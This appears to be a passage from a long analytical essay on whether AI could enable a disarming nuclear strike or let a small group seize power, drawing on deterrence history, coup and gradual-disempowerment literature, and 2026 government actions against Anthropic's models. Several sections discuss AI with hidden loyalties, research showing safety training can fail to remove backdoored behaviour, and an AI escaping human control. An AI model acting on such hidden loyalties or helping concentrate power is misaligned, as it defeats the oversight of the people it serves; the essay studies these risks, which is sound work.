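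Fearon's reply is that hiding can also improve. A threatened state can deploy decoys, keep bombers in the air or bury spare weapons. If the oceans became transparent, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Russia in Lake Baikal and China in Qinghai Lake, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not follow. Commanders could also choose routes by tossing a coin, which no amount of intelligence can predict. (Randomness only defeats prediction, however. A sensor that can see the submarine doesn't need to guess where it went.)

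AI could also help hide nuclear forces. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes hypothetical undersea drones that change their signatures to imitate a missile submarine, forcing an attacker to chase dozens of false targets. Both sides in Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys to make the enemy waste ammunition. The essay concludes that a decisive advantage in the contest between hiding and finding might be brief and hard to recognise while it lasted.

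The attacker also has to destroy everything at nearly the same time. If a rival has five submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, there is a 23% chance that at least one survives. One submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, which summarises an interview by 80,000 Hours, applies the same reasoning to whole arsenals. China has roughly 600 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 95% would leave about 30.

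The Cold War offers some evidence for both sides. Pimpale's longer *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reports that in the 1980s the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines and, according to a secret 1983 study, might have been able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Nuclear forces can evidently become much more vulnerable than their owners would like. But the study relied on generous assumptions, and the Soviet Union responded by building quieter submarines, keeping them close to home and putting more missiles on trucks and trains.

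Governments are still responding in this way. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reports that Russia and China have been adapting their forces to assure retaliation as American precision weapons and missile defences improve. Their leaders generally believe the balance is moving in their favour.

### Missile defence

Aschenbrenner's example of effective defence is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel, the United States and their allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. More than half of these were slow drones rather than missiles, and the defenders had days of warning. When Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles that October, dozens got through. Israel could absorb those hits because the warheads were conventional, but a defence against nuclear warheads has to be almost perfect.

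If a defence stops each warhead with probability *p*, and each interception is independent of the others, the chance that none of *n* warheads arrives is

pⁿ

A system that stops each warhead with 99% probability has only a 2% chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 400, and on average four get through. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, it must stop each with about 99.97% probability. The table shows how the chance of a perfect defence changes with the number of warheads.

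| Warheads launched | 99% interception | 99.9% interception | 99.99% interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | 67% | 96% |
| 40 | 67% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Missile defence therefore threatens deterrence most when it follows a first strike. An attacker who destroyed 390 of the 400 warheads on the ground would have a 90% chance of stopping all 10 that remained, if its defences had a 99% chance of intercepting each one.

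A country could in theory reach 99.97% by firing more interceptors at each warhead. Pimpale puts the current American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If eleven of them were fired at the same warhead and their chances were independent, all eleven would miss only about once in 6,500 attempts. Protecting a country from 400 warheads would then take 4,400 interceptors, a hundred times as many as the United States has. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, far more than this would require.

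But the interceptors' chances of success are unlikely to be independent, because they all rely on the same radars, software and communications and face the same enemy tricks. If a warhead looks like a decoy to the first interceptor, it will probably look like one to the others. If there is a 10% chance that the enemy has a trick the whole system cannot handle, the chance of a perfect defence cannot exceed 90%, however many interceptors there are.

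Shared failures can also make the 2% figure too low. A system that stopped all 400 warheads in 99 attacks out of 100, and none in the other, would still have an average interception rate of 99%, but its chance of a perfect defence would be 99% rather than 2%. No government could tell from tests against single missiles whether its system's failures would be shared or independent.

Decoys further increase the number of interceptors a defender needs. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that current systems that intercept missiles in space cannot distinguish warheads from decoys. If each warhead travelled with ten convincing decoys, the defender would need about 48,000 interceptors instead of 4,400. Hitting a missile just after launch, before it releases its decoys, would avoid this problem, but interceptors in orbit are rarely in the right place at the right time. The essay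 estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them in orbit to stop one North Korean missile reliably.

Pimpale thinks AI could make such numbers affordable. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses the arms race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, he argues, the defender can win.

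Pimpale's example assumes that prices fall by a factor of a hundred, but he forecasts only a factor of ten for military hardware in the mid-2030s. It also assumes that one interceptor is enough. At today's accuracy, a defender would need eleven, which would cost $1.1 million, slightly more than the missile, even without decoys. If each interceptor succeeded 90% of the time, four would be enough, at a cost of $400,000. Pimpale could therefore be right about the trend, but AI would have to improve accuracy and solve the decoy problem as well as cut prices.

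Enemy arsenals can grow while a country builds its missile shield. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) cites a US Defense Department report's assessment that China will probably match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s. Even the US government's optimistic estimate was that its planned shield, Golden Dome, would take three years to build, and rivals would see the construction.

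A state can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead. A sufficiently worried state might also try to smuggle weapons into its rival's territory. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked its airfields, which shows how hard it is to close every route. The raid also gives Aschenbrenner's argument some support, since it destroyed bombers that could have carried nuclear weapons.

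### Interfering with command systems

An attacker might not need to destroy a rival's weapons if it could stop anyone from ordering their use. Sheltering commanders in a deep bunker does not protect the networks that carry their orders. The American nuclear command system alone has more than 250 components on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and an AI that was good at hacking might find a way into some of them. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, describes cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent a nuclear response.

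Fearon recommends isolating these systems from outside networks much more strictly than governments do now. Some parts have to use radio, but their operators can combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper, which a hacker can't copy remotely. A cyberattack might gain an attacker a few crucial hours, but Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

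Some states have prepared for the loss of their command systems. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system designed to pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers if an attack cuts off the leadership. An attacker would have to disable Perimeter too. Such systems make deterrence harder to defeat, but they also raise the risk that a false alarm will start a nuclear war.

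The cyber results described earlier show that AI can already break into real companies, though companies rarely protect themselves as well as a nuclear command should. Fearon adds that fear of hidden intrusions could discourage attackers as well as defenders. A general who suspects the enemy is inside his systems has less reason to trust a complicated plan.

He is less confident about attacks on people. If AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who operate nuclear weapons, or the leaders who command them, he says he isn't sure what anyone could do. He thinks an AI with that power would create problems so severe that the threat to nuclear deterrence might not be among the five worst. AI advisers might help leaders recognise manipulation, but only if they trusted those advisers more than the persuader.

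### Weapons that nobody has imagined

Aschenbrenner also suggests that superintelligence might find a way to disable every nuclear weapon remotely. Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they play. Assuming that AI can do anything physics allows means assuming that it can defeat every countermeasure. Fearon thinks this assumption would not even justify racing to build the technology first, because nobody could safely trust their own government with such power.

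This is a good objection to using unknown weapons as the main evidence that a disarming strike is possible, but it doesn't prove that no such weapons will be developed. A strategist in 1900 could have dismissed the atomic bomb on similar grounds. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests narrowing the search to technologies that people already foresee, because an early superintelligence would probably reach those before stranger ones. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one.

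Nobody can realistically test a disarming strike, even one that uses an unforeseen weapon, and Fearon considers this the most important obstacle. A government can test a sensor, an interceptor or a piece of malicious software separately, but it can't rehearse the whole operation against the actual enemy, whose forces are hidden and whose reactions are unknown. Simulations would depend on assumptions about those same unknowns. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could calculate a reliable probability of success for thousands of steps that have never happened together.

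This uncertainty matters less to an attacker that is willing to lose more, so Fearon's argument is strongest for governments that value what their rivals can destroy. A democratic government might not accept a 5% chance of losing a single city. A dictator who expected to lose power anyway might accept much worse odds, and an AI that had escaped human control might not care about losing cities.

Pimpale suggests that the leader might not need to strike, because it could build the system openly and let its rivals conclude that resistance was hopeless. But rivals that can see the system can also work out how to defeat it. If the leader hides the system instead, it cannot use it to threaten anyone, so the system is useful only if the leader attacks before a spy discovers it.

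### How fast forces can adapt

Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If China could design countermeasures seven months after the United States designed its new weapons, China would have those countermeasures well before the United States finished building the weapons. The leader would need a much longer head start, or a way to build satellites and interceptors much faster than its rival could build decoys and missiles.

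For this reason, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats nuclear deterrence mainly as a way to gain time. China could use the time because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its forces and economy might slowly become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be in even more danger. Fearon is more optimistic about them because he thinks even a state without advanced AI has many cheap ways to preserve its ability to retaliate. His view seems right for the next few years, but it is less certain if one side can keep inventing countermeasures a hundred times as fast as the other.

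But fast invention would not automatically favour the attacker. Frederick Kempe, who heads the Atlantic Council, wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model offered a glimpse of a world in which whoever exploits AI first gains the advantage, in attack or defence. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled land invasions and cyberattacks in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) and found that extra investment by both sides helped the attacker at first and the defender later.

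A simplified example shows their cyber result. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find the same share of them independently. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has nine to use. At 50% it has 25, but at 90% it has nine again, and at 99% it has one. Land war follows a similar pattern, because a small army leaves gaps in a long border that a larger one can fill. Fearon also expects AI to help defenders on land, since attackers have to expose themselves to cross open ground.

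The pattern is less reassuring for nuclear deterrence, because a state that wants to retaliate needs its missiles to get through the other side's defences. A defence that improves with investment would therefore help whoever struck first. Hiding nuclear forces might follow a different pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe's work is a reason not to assume that AI favours the attacker, but it does not settle whether a disarming strike would become possible.

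Armed forces also need time to use what their scientists invent. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe study electricity's effect on warfare and find that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly but slowly, with much of the benefit coming through a stronger civilian industry. Warships carried electric searchlights in the nineteenth century, but radar, which mattered far more, did not become important until the Second World War. Navies had to wait for the technology to mature, then build equipment, train operators and change their tactics.

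AI might design the equipment and write the training manuals in days. Fearon doubts it could remove the rest of the delay so easily, because turning a design into a working force involves thousands of decisions by people and organisations that disagree. A government with robot soldiers and automated factories would face fewer such disagreements, but it would still have to launch the satellites, install the interceptors and test whether they worked together while its rivals watched.

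### When leaders believe it is possible

Like Gubrud, Karl Mueller is concerned about fear as well as capability, and he argues in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection that peace depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. A government that expects a rival's AI to give it overwhelming power may consider a preventive attack, even if the AI never does so. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons.

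The danger could begin before anyone has built much of what is needed to overcome nuclear deterrence. Pimpale expects frightened governments to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching missiles as soon as they detect an incoming attack. Launching that early would leave their leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm.

Mueller does not think war is likely to follow automatically, since leaders are usually reluctant to take large risks knowingly and great-power wars are obviously destructive. He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces, but recognises that its government may have little control over such claims because AI companies use them to attract investors.

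Even an honest government would find it difficult to reassure a frightened rival. Because a disarming strike cannot be tested realistically, the leading state should doubt that its own would work, but it also cannot prove to anyone else that the strike would fail.

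## How power could pass to a small group within a country

The strategic argument's fifth premise, that a few people would control the power AI brings, could come true even in a country that had no decisive strategic advantage over any other. The Kim family has nearly total control of North Korea but dominates no other country. A country could also dominate the world while its government remained answerable to voters. In November 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, President Truman's party lost both houses of Congress.

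### Why rulers need people who can refuse

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, declared himself chancellor. The elected ministers fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off the capital's water, gas and electricity. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the city but could not make its civil servants, bankers and workers run it for him, and he gave up after four days.

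Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI that could fight, keep records and run power stations would weaken this check, even if it replaced only some of the people involved. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 accomplices, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%.

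Soldiers don't decide independently whether to refuse an order, because they watch one another and a few who hesitate can start a mutiny. Copies of an AI model are likely to act even more alike. Given an illegal order, a thousand copies will probably all refuse or all obey, depending on which their developers reliably trained the model to do. AI could therefore be a stronger check than human conscience or no check at all, depending on who trains it and how well.

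Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), holds that how a ruler governs depends on how many supporters the ruler needs. The "selectorate" is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the ruler must keep. A ruler with $1 billion to spend and a coalition of 1,000 can give each supporter $1 million. With a coalition of 10 million, the same money is $100 each, and the supporters would probably rather have good roads and honest courts, which benefit everyone else too. If AI systems did the policing and administrative work, a dictator might need the support of only the few people who controlled them.

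The theory is a useful guide to incentives, but it is not a settled finding. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that its main statistical results weaken greatly once researchers separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy in general. The theory also starts from the rules for choosing a leader, which AI might allow a leader to ignore.

Oil states offer a partial comparison, since a government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a longer period, disputed that oil was the cause. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter a great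 deal.

But even oil-rich rulers need soldiers and fear unrest. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in housing, jobs and other benefits. A ruler with automated police might have felt no need to make that promise. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could give governments and elites more power while making them less dependent on everyone else, and considers this a more fundamental threat to democracy than deepfakes or disinformation.

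### Taking power with fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider deliberate seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think a small group could take over even an established democracy by using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters.

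One of their three risk factors is AI that is loyal to particular leaders. A president's human staff may follow most orders but refuse an illegal one, while an AI staff might do whatever the president wanted. This loyalty could be open and might look like ordinary discipline. Armed forces have good reason to want obedient machines, since a drone that ignores its commander is dangerous. But someone has to decide in advance what the drone should do if its commander breaks the law.

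A hidden loyalty would be harder to guard against. The AI would appear to serve the government or the public while secretly favouring someone else, such as an executive at the company that trained it. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a case in a leading model. But Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that standard safety training could fail to remove behaviour they had hidden in a model. Inspectors would therefore need better tests than checking whether a model usually behaves well.

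The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for two months before anyone else gets it. If capability doubles every four months, the company's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the one available to courts, journalists and Congress. If an intelligence explosion cut the doubling time to two weeks, the same two-month delay would make the company's AI about 20 times as capable as theirs.

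The three factors are most dangerous together. Exclusive access helps a plotter much less if the AI refuses to take part, and a loyal AI is less of a threat if the plotter's opponents have equally capable AI. Davidson and colleagues identify conditions that would make a coup easier, but their analysis gives little basis for estimating how likely one is.

### Losing influence without a coup

A small group could also gain control without breaking the law. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a worst case of this kind. The paper is an essay rather than a mathematical model, and he treats the outcome as a tail risk, not a forecast. He assumes that AI reaches human level and that capable robots follow. For part of the argument, he also assumes that the best AI stays expensive and its methods secret.

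In Carvalho's scenario, governments want growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They also help fund the companies and protect them from spies. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies buy up suppliers and customers. A business that has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI can't easily go back, so its AI supplier can raise prices and take most of the profit. The supplier can also threaten to cut off a business or a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. It could also deliberately give a disfavoured customer a weakened AI, and the customer might not be able to prove it.

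The other steps in Carvalho's argument do not require a few companies to dominate. He argues that nineteenth-century European elites shared power partly because they feared riots and strikes, and that later elites supported schools and health care because they needed capable workers. Even a feudal lord depended on his peasants. Once machines do the work, this mutual dependence ends. Carvalho imagines a rich family converting its car factory to make robots that cook, clean and farm for the family alone. The family would then sell nothing and hire nobody, so the state would have no sales or wages to tax.

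He also expects AI to suppress unrest. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases helped to quell it. People might also stop learning skills that AI already has, which would make them easier to replace. For example, a teenager who reads that a program beats 85% of entrants in coding competitions has less reason to learn to code. In the worst case, the economy shrinks, a small elite lives in comfort, and most people are destitute or dead.

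The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an elite indifferent to other people would leave them destitute. An elite with no need for other people might still support them, especially if it cost little. If output rose tenfold, giving everyone their present income would take only a tenth of it. Carvalho doubts that elites would do so, because he expects them to live apart from everyone else and lose any sense of a shared identity. But the Gulf monarchies show another possibility, in which citizens live comfortably and have little say in government.

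Owners might also need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) uses a formal model to examine how automation could hurt the owners of capital and technology as well as workers. The model assumes that people buy different goods as they grow richer, and that goods cost less per unit when more are made. A $1 billion phone design, for example, adds $10 to the price of each phone if 100 million people buy one, and $100,000 if only 10,000 do. Owners who expected to lose their mass market would have a selfish reason to make sure other people could still afford their products, unless AI also made those products almost free to design.

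*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process in which nobody has to want power. In their account, firms replace workers because their competitors have done so, officials hand over decisions because AI makes them at lower cost, and people spend more time with machine-made culture. Each change makes the next one easier, and citizens lose influence even if every AI follows its instructions. Eventually the elite might lose control too, since an owner who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind owners who did not.

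Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call dangers like this "systemic". They arise from the combined decisions of many people, none of whom intended the result, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Rose Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of power could likewise arrive without a dramatic end to democracy. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi introduces, she suggests that law, elections and strikes might continue to exist but stop having much effect. A strike by bus drivers, for instance, would achieve nothing if the buses drove themselves.

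Taxes are one place to look for early signs. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. If wages collapsed, the government would have to raise much more from companies and capital. Carvalho thinks it would have to negotiate with the AI industry, which would then gain a say over government spending. That would make the United States more like an oil state, relying on AI companies for revenue as oil states rely on oil.

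Pensioners are a problem for the strongest version of this account, because they show that economic usefulness is not the only source of power. They produce little and rarely strike, but they have great political influence in most democracies because they vote and officials obey whoever wins elections. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that younger people who work, serve in the army and expect to grow old themselves have always upheld pensioners' rights. Nobody knows whether those rights would survive if everyone were in the pensioners' position.

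### Governments, companies and Claude Fable 5

Private companies have built the most capable AI so far, so they are obvious candidates for the small group. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences (2026)*, which has not been peer reviewed, links AI's need for computing power to the concentration of capital and to the technology industry's interest in shaping its own regulation. But lobbying a government is very different from overpowering it. Parliament took away the East India Company's powers in 1858, even though the company had ruled much of India with its own army.

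Events in 2026 gave some idea of who would win such a contest today. In April, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, because it thought the model was too good at hacking for general release. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to give those companies time to strengthen their defences. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse and reserved Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a select group.

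At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

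Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions on some of its most powerful Claude AI models*, the company replied that the flaw was narrow and that other AI models could find the same "relatively simple" vulnerabilities. It warned that applying this standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

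The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Mythos 5 was restored only to a vetted group of American organisations. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access to its models.

The episode supports Paul Christiano's doubt that an economically powerful firm could defy everyone else. The government cut the public off from a leading company's best product in an evening, and the company complied. This shows that the government can still make American companies obey it, though it doesn't prove that the government would win against a company with far more capable AI.

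This episode is less reassuring about power within the government. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. President Trump had signed an executive order that month to create a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Yet Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Without a new law from Congress, one department had something close to a veto over a commercial AI model for nearly three weeks.

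An earlier dispute is more relevant to the power to refuse. Anthropic wanted formal limits barring the armed forces from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When negotiations failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to News Anyway, the government usually reserves that label for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. An appeals court declined to suspend the label in April, but a federal judge in the other case temporarily blocked it.

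Anthropic acted rather like an officer who refuses an order, but a government can replace a single unwilling supplier. Refusal is a much stronger check if every capable developer insists on the same limits, or if the law requires them.

### What could stop a small group

Competition is the most immediate obstacle. A company that threatened to cut off its customers would lose them to rivals, if those rivals had AI that was nearly as good and did not join in the threat. Open-weight models also weaken the threat, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Carvalho concedes that cheap AI which anyone could run would remove the companies' power to coerce people by denying access. But a company running a million copies would still have an advantage over a citizen running one on a laptop, and Carvalho expects people with capital and connections to use AI to gain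 market power.

Those copies need chips and electricity, which other people supply. Carvalho reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92% of the world's advanced processors, so a group that seized power in the United States would still depend on Taiwan for new ones. Utility workers could also disconnect a data centre, as Berlin's workers cut off the power in 1920. These checks may not last. Chips work for years after delivery, and workers would have little ability to shut down a data centre with its own power station and robot maintenance.

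Courts can act before a group has enough power to ignore them. A judge was able to block Hegseth's label because officials still expected to obey her court. A ruling would have much less effect if AI systems carried out the government's orders and were instructed to disregard the ruling.

Elites are also rarely united. A general who helps a president take total power loses the protection of the law and may be removed next. The same fear of being next might stop Davidson's hundred property owners from forming a bloc of fifty-one. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on such rivalries, or on a sympathetic faction within the elite. This fear deters people less if AI lets one person act before the others notice.

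AI could also strengthen citizens and oversight. A small newspaper could use it to compare thousands of government contracts, and a legislature could check a ministry's claims without hiring hundreds of analysts. If publicly available AI remained nearly as capable as the government's, plots might become harder to hide. But exposing an abuse helps only if someone can punish it, so oversight tools would be most useful early, while elections and courts still have power.

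### Protecting against the few and the many

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, and to have independent experts test models for hidden loyalties. They also want several companies to supply AI to the armed forces, and several branches of government to have access to the strongest systems. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), propose spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

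Carvalho proposes that competition policy, which now mainly protects consumers from high prices, also limit how much of the economy one person controls. In his example, a person holds 51% of a company, which holds 51% of ten others, each of which holds 51% of ten more. The person controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim to only about 30% of their profits. A regulator that looked at each industry separately might see no monopoly. Carvalho also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as many countries choose juries, because a group would find it harder to capture a legislature if nobody knew in advance who would sit in it.

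These proposals go well beyond technical AI safety. Banerjee, Blin and colleagues (2026) argue that making individual models behave better cannot fully address failures in political institutions. A model could give accurate, polite answers and refuse to explain how to make a bomb, yet still help a minister govern without the civil servants who might have objected.

Many of the proposals would spread access to powerful AI, which conflicts with the reason for restricting Mythos 5. If each holder of a dangerous model has an independent 1% chance of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse rises from 1% with one holder to about 63% with a hundred. A single misuse, such as the release of an engineered virus, might cause a catastrophe that the other holders could not stop. But they can resist an attempt to seize power. Wider access may therefore make a coup less likely and a biological attack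 more likely. An international monopoly on AI development would raise the same trade-off on a larger scale.

Developers can reduce the conflict by offering the public a version of a model that helps with law, business and research but refuses to design weapons, and reserving its other uses for vetted specialists. Anthropic tried this by separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5. But someone has to choose the specialists, and in June one company and one government department largely controlled that choice.

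Several institutions could share control over how the model is used without each holding a copy. For example, a court might have to authorise unusual uses, and auditors who report to the legislature might examine records of what the AI did. Officials have good reasons to keep a dangerous model's uses secret, but the same secrecy could hide misuse. The auditors would therefore need full access to the records and protection from dismissal by the people they were investigating.

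## What the atomic monopoly and the Spanish conquests show

No one has yet had a monopoly on advanced AI, so people who argue about what its holder could do often turn to history. Those who expect a small leader to take over the world can cite Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had brought down the Aztec Empire by August 1521. A possible counterexample is the United States, which had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 but did not take over the world.

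An analogy is evidence only if the two cases share a cause. The St Francis Dam in California collapsed in 1928, partly because it stood on weak rock. That is a good reason to worry about a new dam on similar rock, but not about one that is merely the same height. It is harder to say what advanced AI would have to share with Cortés's conquest or the atomic bomb for the comparison to hold. The choice of cases also matters, because someone who studied only collapsed dams would overestimate how often dams collapse.

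### Bombs, electricity and gods

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some study the first attempts to control the bomb, and others deterrence, international agencies or safety rules for power stations. Hatz finds that these writers use nuclear history as a vocabulary for discussing strategy, as a warning about failed policies, and as a way to make radical proposals easier to discuss. These uses do not depend on AI being much like a bomb, and she argues that the differences can also be instructive.

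Her defence is fair, but it doesn't extend to forecasting. If someone predicts that a lead in AI won't bring supremacy because a lead in atomic bombs didn't, their reasoning depends on the two technologies being alike in whatever decided the outcome.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, collected 55 analogies in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023) and noted what each one emphasises to policymakers. Comparing AI to electricity draws attention to its many uses and who profits from them, while comparing it to nuclear weapons draws attention to races between states. "God-like AI" suggests a force beyond human understanding or control. The strategic argument uses all three comparisons, but no past technology fits all three at once.

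Such comparisons can influence policy, though perhaps not by much. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read a description of crime as a "beast" were more likely to favor law and order than those who read of it as a "virus". Law and order was still the more popular choice in both groups.

### Two bombs in 1945, 170 in 1949

The American monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first test in New Mexico in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The table compares US Department of Energy figures with the higher figures in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. In 1993 the Energy Secretary released official figures for the early years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

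| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs, official count | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 |
| Bombs, NRDC | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 | 369 |
| Total explosive power, official (kilotons) | 40 | 180 | 260 | 1,250 | 4,190 | 9,530 |

The air force could not have used even this many bombs. In April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that no bombs were ready to drop. A year later, assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Each bomb weighed about four and a half tonnes, and crews had to hoist it into the aircraft from a pit. About thirty bombers could carry one, and they needed bases in Britain or elsewhere overseas to reach most Soviet targets. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay ordered his crews to make a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude, and no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

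The planners also had trouble choosing targets, because the Soviet atomic sites were widely scattered and American intelligence about them was poor (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities, if it went entirely to plan, would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industry by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to prevent the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe.

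### How the Soviet Union caught up

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. That was a good estimate, but many officials preferred to believe the monopoly would last longer. A joke in wartime Washington was that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

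The Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also passed on secrets. Stalin decided to copy the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki.

Some of the help came from the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the United States had built the bomb, which the American government published in August 1945. Groves supported publication, partly to mark out what scientists could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that the first edition mentioned an unexpected problem in the reactors at Hanford, Washington, and that Groves removed the passage from the second. Soviet readers compared the two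 editions and noticed the deletion.

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building the atomic bomb. The bomb was still expensive, and one historian thinks the Soviet programme cost more than the American one. Even with the design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. By contrast, a thief who stole the weights of an AI model would need only enough computers to run them.

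### What the monopoly could not buy

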